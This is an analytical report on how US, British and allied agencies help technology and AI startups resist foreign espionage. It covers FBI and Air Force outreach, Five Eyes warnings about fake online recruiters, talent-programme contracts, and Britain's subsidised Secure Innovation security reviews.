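Founders who don't want to contact the FBI can read the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a series of bulletins that each cover one foreign intelligence threat, its likely effects and ways to reduce it. Anyone can ask to join the mailing list. The Center issued "Safeguarding Western Tech Startups" in September 2025 and bulletins on commercial electronic locks and non-traditional collectors in the spring of 2026. In October 2026 officials urged business leaders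 in another bulletin to vet their foreign partners.

The Center published three bulletins in the series in 2025, whereas the FBI's ANSIR list once sent some subscribers 63 advisories in a year. The bulletins can be much more substantial than those advisories. *Safeguarding Academia* runs to more than 30 pages and describes real recruitment approaches, including one by a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour and turned out to be a front for China's army. An engineer who had read about that firm would have been quicker to distrust the consultant from Singapore.

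Several reorganisations have put this work in doubt. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a plan in August 2025 to dissolve three centres in her office, which dealt with foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, but not the Counterintelligence Center. Officials told Defense One that only Congress could close that center, but that the administration could still reduce it to a shell. A former official said that an earlier reshuffle had already cut its leadership from six senior and assistant directors to a single acting director. *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (Faulders and Schulze, 2026) reported that Bill Pulte, the new acting director, started dismissing staff across the parent office in June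 2026 after promising to cut hundreds of jobs.

The Center has regained some of its leadership since then. Its parent office, ODNI, still listed George Street as the Center's director that summer, and by September the Center's home page also listed a deputy and an executive director. The page still offers industry outreach, warnings, written resources and training on insider threats and personnel security. The number of people left to do this work is not public.

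A startup that only reads the bulletins may notice no difference. The cuts would do more harm to work that needs staff, such as sending the director to Alabama to answer questions, or combining what a dozen agencies know about one recruiting campaign into a warning.

### What cleared firms receive and owe

If the same consultant had called an engineer at a cleared firm, the engineer would have had to tell the facility security officer, whom every such firm must have. The firm would then have passed the report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and also to the FBI if it suggested actual espionage, so reporting would not have depended on a founder's judgement. Employees with clearances must also report foreign travel, and the firm must disclose foreign ownership and reduce any influence that comes with it.

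An official quoted by Vergun, of the Pentagon's news service, said that the agency receives about 30,000 reports of suspicious contacts each year, which analysts narrow to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. The agency uses these to identify which technologies, companies and people are most at risk, and sends its findings back to industry in an annual threat report. It also publishes an unclassified version that the startup can read.

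On those figures, roughly six out of seven reported contacts never become a credible report. Staff at cleared firms must report them anyway. A founder with no such duty may well decide that one odd phone call isn't worth reporting, and the FBI then can't match it with the other three. GAO found a similar weakness at universities. The FBI relies on their tips to identify possible collectors, but its relationships with universities vary, and GAO recommended that the FBI strengthen them.

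To get these benefits, a cleared firm must commit staff time, undergo inspections and accept limits on who may own it. At a startup of 40 people, one full-time security officer would be 2.5 percent of the workforce. The rules would also cover only the firm's classified work, so the training data that interested the consultant might be no better protected than before.

### Intelligence chiefs and Air Force agents in Silicon Valley

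In October 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, brought the heads of the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services to Silicon Valley. It was the five officials' first public appearance together. They warned about Chinese theft of technology in a discussion at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and met technology executives, investors and academics at an FBI summit in nearby Palo Alto. By coming in person, they signalled that the warning was no longer only for defence contractors.

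Attention from five intelligence chiefs can help an executive persuade a board to spend money on security, but the summit was less useful to companies too small to be invited. When Casey spoke in Alabama three months later, he described investors who hide their links to hostile governments by routing money through third countries or taking a series of small stakes. This is a particular risk for startups, which need the money and expect investors to ask about the technology. Casey advised any company with doubts about an investor to contact its local FBI office.

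In 2017 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations had an agent driving around the Bay Area to meet founders, researchers and venture capitalists, according to Brading's *From the Valley to the Battlefield*. In October 2020 the office set up eight National Security Detachments in technology centres such as Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin. They offer counterintelligence, law enforcement and analytical support at the earliest stages of research, often to companies that have never sold anything to the military. Special Agent Raleigh Wilson justifies this by arguing that an opponent could still obtain a technology the American military never buys.

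By that reasoning almost any capable AI startup qualifies. Wilson has put the number of businesses, research institutes and other bodies working on technology "we might want to protect" at over 40,000 (quoted in Brading, *Inside OSI's fight against global tech transfer*). A detachment of ten agents, each visiting a different organisation every working day, would need about 17 years to see them all. The agents therefore have to choose, and they will tend to favour technology with a military use. Sensors for self-driving cars would probably get a visit before a model that summarises hospital notes.

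Both of Brading's articles come from the office's own public affairs staff, and neither includes a count of thefts prevented. The main evidence in the part on the detachments' successes is that senior officials liked their briefings on foreign money in venture capital and asked for more detail.

*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November 2026 that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say that help is often one-sided. Both may be right. One of the Air Force agents told Brading that findings from places like Silicon Valley go into congressional briefings, Pentagon policy and wider intelligence work. That may be valuable to the country, but founders who answer agents' questions about investors and suspicious visitors don't see the results.

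The agencies also do some of this work together. In August 2023 the Center, the FBI and the Air Force issued a joint warning to the commercial space industry. An AI startup can hear from both an Air Force agent and an FBI coordinator. If something goes wrong, the FBI is the safer one to call unless the startup works on an Air Force programme.

### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

In testimony to the House intelligence committee, David Feith started from the problem that Wilson's figure of 40,000 illustrates, which is that the government cannot look after every startup. It therefore has to notice when one becomes important. He says a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when it comes to hold technology that Chinese intelligence has every reason to acquire. This could happen when a quantum device reaches a meaningful level of capability, a new material becomes essential to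 missile production, or a space startup becomes central to military communications.

Past that point, Feith wants the government to offer what he calls a graduated partnership. Besides the designated contact and the voluntary security assessment, a company would get better threat intelligence and help with cyber defence, insider threats and foreign investors. It would take on binding duties only if it later did classified or sensitive work. He says the government has to make the relationship valuable, so that a founder who faces a suspicious approach knows whom to call and gets useful help, unlike the imaginary startup, which had to find the number itself and got little help.

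Feith's plan for deciding who has crossed the threshold is thin. He would have the intelligence agencies lead a formal effort with the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Defense will look for weapons, Energy for fusion and Commerce for exports, so they may all overlook a company that sells AI to hospitals. The rules that govern intelligence agencies also treat American companies as "US persons" and restrict what the agencies may collect and keep about them. A list of promising domestic startups compiled by intelligence agencies would be controversial even if every entry came from public sources.

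The FBI seems the better choice to run it, since the bureau already has field offices and the legal authority to work inside the country. Commerce may also become better equipped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill, not yet law, that would create a counterintelligence office in that department.

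It is also unclear which signs the officials would look for. Feith's examples are easy to recognise in hindsight, but an AI startup's importance may depend on a training method that only six people understand. Officials could watch how much computing power a company buys, but they would miss a small team that had found a way to train with very little. Results on public tests appear only after the model exists, when a thief may already want it. A run of suspicious approaches would be strong evidence that a foreign service considers the company important, but by then Beijing would have noticed the company before US officials did, which is what Feith wants to avoid.

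Including a company in Feith's lower tier by mistake does little harm, because the company loses only a few hours to a security assessment. The burden on the government is larger. If one in a hundred of Wilson's 40,000 organisations crossed the threshold, 400 would need a designated contact. In 2014 the FBI's coordinators, about 80 in all, each kept up nearly 190 contacts on average, and with that many they could offer each contact little more than a mailing list would.

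Founders might also decline the help. Many startups employ engineers from China, Iran or Russia, who may hear "counterintelligence partnership" and conclude that their employer is about to investigate them. Foreign customers may think the product now serves the US government. An assessor who finds a breach of export rules may have to report it, and being labelled "strategically significant" could complicate selling the company to a foreign buyer. Founders may also doubt that the voluntary part will stay voluntary. Feith limits the later obligations for startups, but he wants a "compact" under which the largest AI laboratories meet serious standards for access, monitoring and incident response in exchange for classified intelligence and help with vetting. Ambitious founders hope to run one of those laboratories in a few years, so they may expect to face the same standards.

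Some of these objections would weaken if companies could apply for an assessment themselves. A founder who has just had a strange call has information that the government lacks, and is more likely to welcome an assessment than one who receives an unexpected letter. Officials could then search only for important companies that don't realise they are important. But the most careless companies would be the last to apply.

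The same Senate bill would set up a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center shares intelligence and threat information with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. These companies are the easiest to identify, and most already employ people who can use the information. The pilot would not cover the 40-person startup unless it became a frontier developer.

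## Campaigns against fake recruiters and foreign talent schemes

Companies that officials have not noticed can still read public warnings. Since 2020, American and British agencies have issued several about foreign spies who pose as recruiters or consultants, like the imaginary caller from Singapore. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), describes the method stage by stage.

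### How an online approach develops

In older cases, the recruiter contacted the target first. In 2017, Chinese intelligence had someone pose as a corporate headhunter on a professional networking site and message Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with a failing consulting business and growing debts. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, posed as a consultant to recruit Americans for Chinese intelligence. After he contacted a few people on the site, its algorithm suggested more, and he called it "relentless". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center described both cases in a September 2020 press release.

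Recruiters increasingly advertise jobs and let their targets come to them, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. They post on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork and rank CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. This approach is harder to warn people about, because job applicants expect to hear from strangers.

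The first chance to stop this kind of recruitment comes before an applicant sends a CV. The fake companies often look legitimate and claim to be outside China, so a good website proves little. An applicant would learn more by finding and calling a former client or employee. Revealing less online also helps. Andrew Hampton, who heads the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), said in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that people could keep using networking sites but shouldn't "tell the world" that they hold a security clearance. Similarly, an AI engineer could leave out which unreleased model they work on.

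If there is an interview, the recruiter holds it online, hides their identity and may ask about the applicant's government contacts. The recruiter might instead ask an AI engineer which team they work on and which systems they can access. One such question may be innocent, but an applicant has good reason to withdraw if the interviewer keeps returning to the subject.

The recruiter then asks for a trial report on a broad topic, such as trade or China's relations with another country. Reports pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. A warning would probably work best at this stage, because the writer has given nothing away, has nothing to hide from an employer, and has a name and some messages to show to whoever handles security. NZSIS warns that by the time people realise the client is not genuine, they have often already shared things they otherwise would not have.

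The recruiter then says the client wants more privileged information. At some point the conversation also moves to an encrypted messaging app, where the job site's fraud staff can no longer see it. Many honest businesses use these apps, so the move is most suspicious when it comes with a request for inside knowledge. Someone who has learned to expect the two together can still refuse and lose only the next fee.

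After that, the recruiter relies largely on money, offering more for more sensitive material and often paying from the account of someone the recruit has never met. Mallory received $25,000 on his trips to China, and on the second trip an intelligence officer gave him a device for sending classified information secretly. One of Yeo's sources, a State Department employee, confided that he was unhappy at work and short of money, and later wrote a paid report about a serving Cabinet member. If a source in this position wants to stop, the recruiter can expose what they have already done. A poster about fake profiles won't help much by then, but confidential legal advice or a colleague who notices odd questions might.

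### The June 2026 bulletin and the seized websites

On 3 June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies published their bulletin warning about China's military intelligence services. They aimed it mainly at people with security clearances, military personnel, and others with indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think tank staff. They did not mention AI companies.

The agencies stressed that information can be useful without being secret. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) noted that applicants often have no direct access to classified material, and that recruiters press them for "non-public" information on policy or military matters instead. NPSA called a person's insights and contacts potential "pieces of the jigsaw". Similarly, at an AI company, one engineer's remark about filtering data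 may mean little until someone combines it with another's remark about chip orders.

The agencies asked people to contact their organisation's security office if they are approached. In the American version, they also listed FBI channels for people at startups without a security office.

A week later, on 10 June, US authorities seized 13 web domains belonging to supposed consultancies and foundations, with names such as Centrik Global Consulting, GeoIndopacific and Gulf Peace Foundation. According to the Justice Department's summary of the affidavit behind the warrants, the people responsible had allegedly been creating the sites since November 2023, using invented or stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. They advertised for analysts and consultants, paid relatively large sums for research reports and pressed candidates for "exclusive" or "insider" information. They also had recruits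 sign contracts and confidentiality agreements, which made the firms look genuine and would have given recruits a reason to keep the work secret.

The targets were current and former security clearance holders and other Americans with access to sensitive government information. The alleged crimes were conspiracy to bribe current and former public officials, identity theft and international money laundering. No court has tested these claims at trial. The Justice Department referred in its headline to "suspected Chinese agents", while the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky blamed China's intelligence services outright. The people behind the sites denied that any foreign government was involved.

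The Chinese embassy in Washington called the alleged espionage threat "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", The American Bazaar reported. China's foreign ministry had earlier described the bulletin to The Record in the same words, and said the Five Eyes were the world's largest intelligence network and the real threat. Western spying may well be extensive, but that isn't evidence about who built the 13 websites.

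Officials named no defendants and did not say how many people had sold reports. A new domain costs a few dollars, so the same recruiters could return under other names. The seizures may have been more useful as a warning to people already working for these firms, whom few public warnings reach. The FBI replaced each site with a notice explaining the seizure, and anyone halfway through a commission would have seen it on their next visit.

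Little in the method depends on the target having a government job. In its note on Rozhavsky's 2026 video, Steptoe lists source code and research data among the things foreign recruiters want from companies, and advises employers to watch for unusual offers of paid "consulting" work. Wellfound, one of the hiring platforms in the affidavit, specialises in startup jobs. Within an AI company, policy staff and former intelligence officers may be the most like the bulletin's targets, since many of them have held clearances, know officials and write reports for a living.

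Unlike people with security clearances, who work with documents marked secret, AI engineers have to judge which parts of their own expertise belong to their employer, often in the middle of a friendly conversation. Genuine research firms also pay experts for an hour of their time, so a rule against all paid calls would prohibit many legitimate ones.

Former employees can be targets too. Reuters had earlier reported that a similar network of supposed consultancies was trying to recruit federal workers who had just lost their jobs. A laid-off AI engineer still remembers how a model was trained, may need the money and no longer gets security briefings.

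### Think Before You Link

Britain's Think Before You Link campaign explicitly includes technology companies. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) in 2023, released the campaign's videos and posters to the public in 2020. CPNI's campaign page, *Think before you link*, listed people in business and universities with access to "commercially sensitive technology or research" among the likely targets, a description that fits much of an AI company's staff.

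The campaign asks people to do four things when a doubtful profile contacts them: recognise it, realise the threat, report it and remove it from their network. NPSA tells staff to report the profile to their security manager. The trade body techUK (2021) also listed the networking site and the Centre as places to report it, which is more useful to a firm without a security manager. NPSA's plan for employers sets aside four to six weeks for preparation, twelve weeks for activity and four weeks for studying the reports that come in. A 40-person startup would probably put up the posters but not carry out the rest of the plan.

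In May 2022 the UK government added a free phone app, developed with behavioural scientists. The app's profile reviewer helps users work out whether an account may be fake, according to the government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online*. On the same day the University of Portsmouth released a survey of 1,000 British professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for work. Three quarters said they had knowingly received connection requests from suspicious profiles. When asked what fake profiles were for, 80 percent said fraud and 64 percent said economic espionage. More than half could not name a state that used them.

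Many professionals already notice odd profiles, but it is harder for the campaign to get them to report one. Someone who takes a profile for an ordinary scam will delete the request, and the security team never learns that colleagues received the same one. Most fake profiles probably are ordinary scams. LinkedIn blocked 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021.

British officials have given several figures for the number of people approached, and they don't add up to a trend:

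- In May 2021 techUK cited an MI5 estimate that hostile states had used fake profiles to approach 10,000 government officials over five years.
- In May 2022 the government announced that over 10,000 people "from across society" had been targeted in the last year. In the same announcement MI5's head, Ken McCallum, spoke of over 10,000 "disguised approaches", without giving a period.
- In October 2023 McCallum said that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in Britain, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on 'epic' scale*.

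The figures cover different groups and periods, so they do not establish that approaches doubled in about 18 months. The last figure is for China alone and may include the earlier cases. The figures count approaches, and officials have not published how many people replied or gave anything away. The scale is plausible, since Germany's domestic intelligence agency reported in 2017 that Chinese services had targeted more than 10,000 Germans in nine months.

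There is little evidence of the campaign's reach. The Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reported over 85,000 views for a short run of LinkedIn advertisements aimed at public sector workers. That is good value for what it described as a small investment, but the number of views doesn't show whether anyone refused a commission as a result.

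McCallum gave the 20,000 figure at the Stanford meeting of the five security chiefs. City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* also quoted his message to people working on cutting-edge technology: "geopolitics is interested in you, even if you're not interested in geopolitics."

### The Nevernight Connection

The FBI and the Counterintelligence Center made *The Nevernight Connection*, a 30-minute film about the same danger. They showed it to American intelligence staff in August 2020 and released it to the public on 30 September. Roll Call reported that the FBI also wanted it to reach executives at leading technology companies.

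The film's main character, Landry, is a former intelligence official whom a foreign service finds through a fake profile. He sells a throwaway research report for $1,500, according to ClearanceJobs' *NCSC and FBI Warn of Insider Threats via Social Platforms* (2020). His contact then asks him to get the latest information from former Navy colleagues. After giving a speech, Landry receives an envelope of $100 bills and sees a news story about another American arrested for helping China. By then he has sent classified information over the messaging app WeChat. Investigators, who noticed him because of the questions he was asking his old colleagues, arrest him when he flies home.

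The film is based on the Mallory and Yeo cases, so its main character has government secrets to sell. When Alan Kohler, then head of FBI counterintelligence, launched the film, he mentioned a case closer to the AI industry. In 2018 Belgium arrested a Chinese intelligence officer for trying to steal trade secrets from an American he had targeted on LinkedIn, then extradited him to the United States.

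Along with the film, the two agencies advised people never to accept online invitations from strangers, even friends of friends. They also advised people to try to confirm invitations by other means, report suspicious approaches and be careful what they post about their work. They asked current and former clearance holders who think a foreign service has targeted them to call their local FBI office.

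Few people in technology will follow the first rule, because founders meet investors, and researchers find jobs and collaborators, through messages from strangers. The Portsmouth researchers estimated that 16.8 million LinkedIn users in Britain may have accepted contacts they didn't know. The British advice to examine a profile is easier to follow. But both campaigns were designed for cases where the recruiter sends the first message, so their rules don't fit someone who has answered a job advertisement. A useful warning for that person would cover the second report and the request for something "exclusive".

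### What a talent programme contract can require

A fake recruiter hides the foreign state's involvement, but people who join a talent programme usually know who is paying them. Advice on spotting false profiles therefore doesn't help them, and their risk comes mostly from the contract.

The Senate's investigations subcommittee examined Chinese contracts of this kind in 2019 and published them with its hearing, *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2021). A participant typically signs a binding agreement with a Chinese university or research institute, which provides a salary, research money and sometimes a "shadow lab" in China. In return, many participants agree to do work that mirrors their American job. Some contracts give the Chinese side ownership of participants' inventions, and the contracts typically bar participants from disclosing their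 membership.

An AI engineer who signs such a contract could get into trouble without sending any files. Most technology companies already own what their engineers invent at work, so the engineer may have promised the same invention to two employers. Under the secrecy clause, the engineer also can't ask the American employer for permission without breaking the new contract. A warning is most useful before the engineer signs, when a lawyer could read the draft and would probably spot both problems.

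Even so, John Brown, then head of FBI counterintelligence, told the senators that "mere participation" was not illegal. An engineer who tells their employer, gets its consent and teaches only public information would normally face little legal risk, although export controls may still cover some subjects. But Brown said some cases had involved economic espionage, theft of trade secrets or grant fraud. The subcommittee described one participant who downloaded more than 30,000 files from a national laboratory without permission just before returning to China.

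Most of the hearing concerned scientists with federal grants, who have to disclose foreign funding. Most staff at commercial AI companies have no such grants, so their duty to disclose depends on their company's contracts and policies. The company can ask every employee once a year about outside posts and income. If an employee discloses a conflict, the company can settle it early. False answers may later become evidence, as Linwei Ding's programme application did at his trial. Asking everyone also avoids singling out Chinese staff. Michael Lauer of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, told the senators that only a small proportion of scientists had broken the rules, and that his agency knew its actions could affect the morale of honest foreign-born researchers.

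### The FBI's late warning

China announced its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008. It aimed to recruit 2,000 experts and had more than 7,000 by 2017. FBI headquarters did not take control of the response until mid-2018, according to Rob Portman, who chaired the subcommittee. After an eight-month investigation, he concluded that the government had been slow to recognise the threat and still had no coordinated strategy. His colleague Tom Carper complained of the "ineffective and mixed messages" that agencies had given universities and researchers over the years.

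Because of the delay, employers lost an easy way to check their staff. China had published participants' names online but deleted them in October 2018, only months after FBI headquarters took over. A university or company that had received a clear warning in 2015 could have compared those names with its own staff list.

Brown accepted the criticism. He said America had not fully understood the threat in 2008 and that, knowing what it knew now, the FBI wished it "had taken more rapid and comprehensive action". He was less convincing when he called China's decision to hide the names an admission of the programmes' real purpose. By his own account, China removed them after the FBI began making high-profile arrests of participants, when even a harmless programme might have wanted to protect its members from suspicion.

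Brown also listed what the FBI had changed. Its field offices had only had counterintelligence task forces since October 2019. Each office also had staff working full-time with the private sector, whereas ANSIR had allowed only a tenth of an agent's time. His national examples mainly involved universities. The FBI had been meeting the three largest university associations since June 2018, and it held a yearly summit for university presidents. Brown said companies were targets too, but he described no equivalent summit for them.

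## Britain's Secure Innovation programme for technology companies

Britain's Secure Innovation programme is designed for small technology companies. NPSA, MI5's advisory arm, runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They offer founders free guidance and, since 2025, a security review for which the government pays five-sixths of the price.

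### A public body inside MI5

MI5 advised companies through the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure before 2023. In May 2021, the Centre and the National Cyber Security Centre launched Secure Innovation for founders and chief executives of technology startups. Mark Rowe, who writes for the trade magazine Professional Security, observed that "infrastructure" suggests electricity pylons, motorways and banks, so a software founder might reasonably have assumed that the Centre did not advise companies like theirs.

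The government replaced the Centre with NPSA on 13 March 2023. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023) said that threats to Britain now extended far beyond critical infrastructure. NPSA would write for people with little or no security expertise, expand its online training and keep meeting companies in person. The Home Office also promised that "the very latest secret intelligence" would inform the advice. Founders can't check whether it does, and much of NPSA's advice would be familiar to any security consultant.

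NPSA has a wide remit, which also includes helping event venues prepare for terrorist attacks. The Home Office gave no figures for NPSA's staff or budget in the announcement.

Threats to staff and threats to computers can overlap. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023), the booklet for founders, describes a 2020 case in which criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malicious software at a factory. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested a Russian national. NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre write the guidance together, so founders don't have to classify such a bribe as one kind of threat or the other.

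### MI5's warnings to technology companies

Much of the public case for this work has come from speeches by Ken McCallum, MI5's director general. A year after his Stanford warning about Chinese approaches, he said that terrorism and the efforts of autocratic states made up the most complex threat environment the country had ever seen, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024). In October 2025 he said the number of people MI5 investigated for possibly working for a hostile state had risen 35 percent in a year (Paton Walsh, *'A new era'*, 2025).

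Like the FBI's 53 percent in 2015, that figure measures an agency's own caseload. It covers all kinds of work for a hostile state, so it can't show how often anyone approached an AI engineer.

McCallum addressed the industry more directly on 13 October 2026. He said technology startups should "expect to be spied on by foreign actors" and sort out their cybersecurity, according to *'Expect to be spied on'* (Koopman, 2026). Koopman does not report how many startups have been targeted. McCallum's advice was about hacking, but a foreign service can get past good cybersecurity by recruiting an employee who has a password.

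When McCallum discussed AI itself, he focused mostly on how attackers could use it. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) mentions tailored propaganda, drones and, as his greatest concern about misuse, terrorists developing biological weapons. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The centre's job is to assess threats from AI, not to provide a service to AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomed the centre as a response to dangers such as AI-generated terrorist broadcasts.

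Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, publishes advice for businesses applying for a security review. The page, *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, lists AI, advanced materials and biotechnology as industries in which states show "particular interest". It gives no example of an incident at an AI company.

### The guidance as a founder meets it

If the 40-person San Francisco startup were in Manchester, its founder could begin with a free online questionnaire, which has 25 questions, takes five to ten minutes and produces a list of actions for the company. NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre designed it for technology firms of up to 50 people, according to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*.

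Under the quick start guide, a company makes one board member responsible for security, identifies the assets it depends on, and adds the threats to those assets to the business risks it already tracks. People with special knowledge count as assets. For this startup, the list might include the model weights, the code that filters hospital data and, though a founder might easily forget them, the two engineers who know why the third training run failed.

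The full booklet follows five principles: know the threats, secure your environment, secure your products, secure your partnerships and secure your growth. Much of it is ordinary good practice, such as strong passwords, backups and limits on who can open what. NPSA admits that a small company can't protect everything against every threat, and advises it to start by putting barriers around its most critical assets. An AI company's most critical assets are usually its model weights.

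NPSA advises companies to work out which jobs carry the most risk and check applicants for those jobs more thoroughly. The checks can cover identity, right to work, education, past jobs, financial and criminal records, references and public information. Contractors and temporary staff need screening too. Screening might catch some of the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic described, but it won't identify an honest engineer whom a foreign service approaches a year later.

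For existing staff, NPSA recommends regular training, an easy way to report concerns without blame, and a supportive response when someone's behaviour changes. It describes an employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly stayed in contact with Chinese officials about jobs for two years. He travelled to China for interviews, resigned, copied company secrets to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket. Law enforcement officers stopped him before he boarded. NPSA argues that strong monitoring of travel, computer use and memory cards could have revealed what he was doing. But a company that treats every trip to China as a warning sign may lose the trust of the staff it relies on to report suspicious approaches.

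NPSA wants founders to ask why they are collaborating with an investor or partner, who that party is, what they will share and how a contract will protect it. The booklet describes a British engineering company that accepted a takeover offer from an overseas investor. Before the sale went through, the company provided training and revealed technology in return for part of the price. Two years later the investor still hadn't completed the purchase and blamed difficulty getting approval from its own government. By then the company had lost its licence to make military equipment for western powers because of its links with the investor, and it was close to insolvency. An AI startup in the same position could withhold its training methods until the buyer has paid in full.

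The government can also screen investments under the National Security and Investment Act, which covers AI. A separate edition of NPSA's *Secure Innovation* gives early-stage investors questions to ask startups they may back, on the grounds that better security protects their return. Founders may take these questions more seriously when they come from a prospective investor. ARIA, a British public research funder, requires the companies it funds to take reasonable account of the guidance.

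NPSA's booklet gives brief advice on travel, telling companies to consider whether a trip adds risks and to take appropriate steps. It covers the law in more detail. Passing on technical knowledge can require an export licence even when nobody ships a product, so an engineer could break export rules in a conversation. Some governments can also demand data that a company stores in their country or sends through it.

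The booklet is least helpful on what to do after a suspicious approach. NPSA advises companies to assume that they will suffer a breach and to keep a list of people who could help identify it, such as their web host, IT support and insurer. These contacts can do little for an engineer who has had a suspicious call from an overseas consultant. Think Before You Link, NPSA's campaign on fake profiles, covers such approaches, but founders need to know about it to use it.

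### A £3,000 review for £500

Founders who want an expert to examine their own company can apply for a Secure Innovation Security Review. It costs £3,000 including tax, of which the government pays £2,500 and the company £500. According to Innovate UK, which runs the scheme, an applicant must:

- be registered and trading in the UK, with fewer than 250 people;
- work in one of the sensitive areas covered by the investment act, which include AI, or in certain other priority industries;
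- have received no more than £315,000 of certain small public subsidies in any three-year period;
- be willing to spend staff time, and possibly money, on security and complete a follow-up after six months.

The 40-person startup would probably qualify. It would choose a reviewer from an approved list of security professionals who have trained with NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre. The reviewer visits the company, compares its security with a framework written by the two agencies, and recommends improvements in a report. The review doesn't include an attempt to hack the company's systems, and the company has to pay for the improvements itself. It also gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in basic computer security.

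Innovate UK's *North Product Design strengthens security and accelerates growth with BAE partnership* (2025) describes a day-long visit by two reviewers to a product design studio in north-west England. When the reviewers asked, "so who are we?", their hosts realised that nobody had looked at their identification. After the visit, the company fitted coded locks, made visitors sign in, introduced background checks for staff and prospective clients, and wrote a policy for foreign travel.

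It also won contracts from the arms maker BAE Systems, and its operations director doubted that this would have happened without Innovate UK's support. The company had sought the review because it hoped to work for BAE. The case study comes from the agency that runs the scheme and doesn't mention any foreign approach, before or after the visit.

Other companies also had mixed motives. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*, an article promoting the scheme, lists worries about cyberattacks and a wish to reassure customers and protect intellectual property from global threats. This mixture probably helps NPSA, because a founder who would not pay £500 to guard against foreign spies may pay it to win a contract, and the reviewer can then also ask about hiring checks.

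The evidence that companies need better security is stronger than the evidence that reviews help. When the government launched the full scheme in July 2025, it cited NPSA figures that 55 percent of companies did no pre-employment screening and 39 percent had only one security measure. According to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, 98 percent of participants in a 2023 pilot said they now knew enough to identify threats to their business, and the same share committed to further action. The government did not say how many companies took part. In the same announcement, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that 98 percent of businesses reported a lack of knowledge to identify threats. He may have been citing another survey, or he may have reversed the pilot's result.

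The government offered up to 500 reviews in the first round, which closed to applications on 31 January 2026, according to Business Wales. Innovate UK opened another round with over 300 grants in October 2026, and it plans to support up to 1,000 companies in total by 2029. Grants for 1,000 companies would cost the government £2.5 million. Innovate UK does not say on the scheme's page how many companies have completed a review or how many of them work on AI.

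### How the guidance spread to four allies

The five security chiefs adopted the five principles at their Palo Alto summit in October 2023. On 28 October 2024, all five countries launched guidance under the name Secure Innovation, previously the name of a British initiative, according to techUK's *Launch of Secure Innovation* (2024). A startup with offices in London and San Francisco could now follow much the same advice in both.

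Each country wrote its own version, as NZSIS's *Secure Innovation* explains. The American version, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Quick Start Guide* (2024), describes the threats in nearly the same words as the British booklet and uses the British spelling of "prioritise". It states that the Center accepts no liability for losses caused by errors in the guidance or by following it. Michael Casey, then the Center's director, said the guidance would also help investors protect the companies they had backed, according to ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024).

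The Government of Canada's *Secure Innovation* is also meant for researchers and university leaders, and it ends with a phone number for reporting threats to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service at any hour. That number would help an engineer who received a suspicious call more than anything in the British booklet's advice on incidents.

*The spies guide to keeping secrets* (Wright, 2024) reports that New Zealand's guide runs to 33 pages, while the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation produced a two-page "placemat". A busy founder is more likely to finish the placemat but won't learn much from it about checking an investor.

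Australia's Department of Home Affairs offers more help in a separate factsheet for critical technology companies, *Foreign interference and espionage risks*. It refers them to a government taskforce on foreign interference, which works with part of the industry. Companies can also email the Australian security service's outreach team for a tool to assess foreign partners.

Britain's Five Eyes partners adopted its wording but not its subsidy for reviews. In CSIS's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) and in the American announcement, the agencies promised only guidance and other non-financial resources.

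### What Parliament said

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees MI5 and the other intelligence agencies, published a report on China in July 2023. The committee found that China had penetrated every sector of the British economy, and it called the resources devoted to the problem "completely inadequate". In its response that September, the government argued that the committee had taken most of its evidence in 2020, before important policy changes, and cited the creation of NPSA as one of the improvements.

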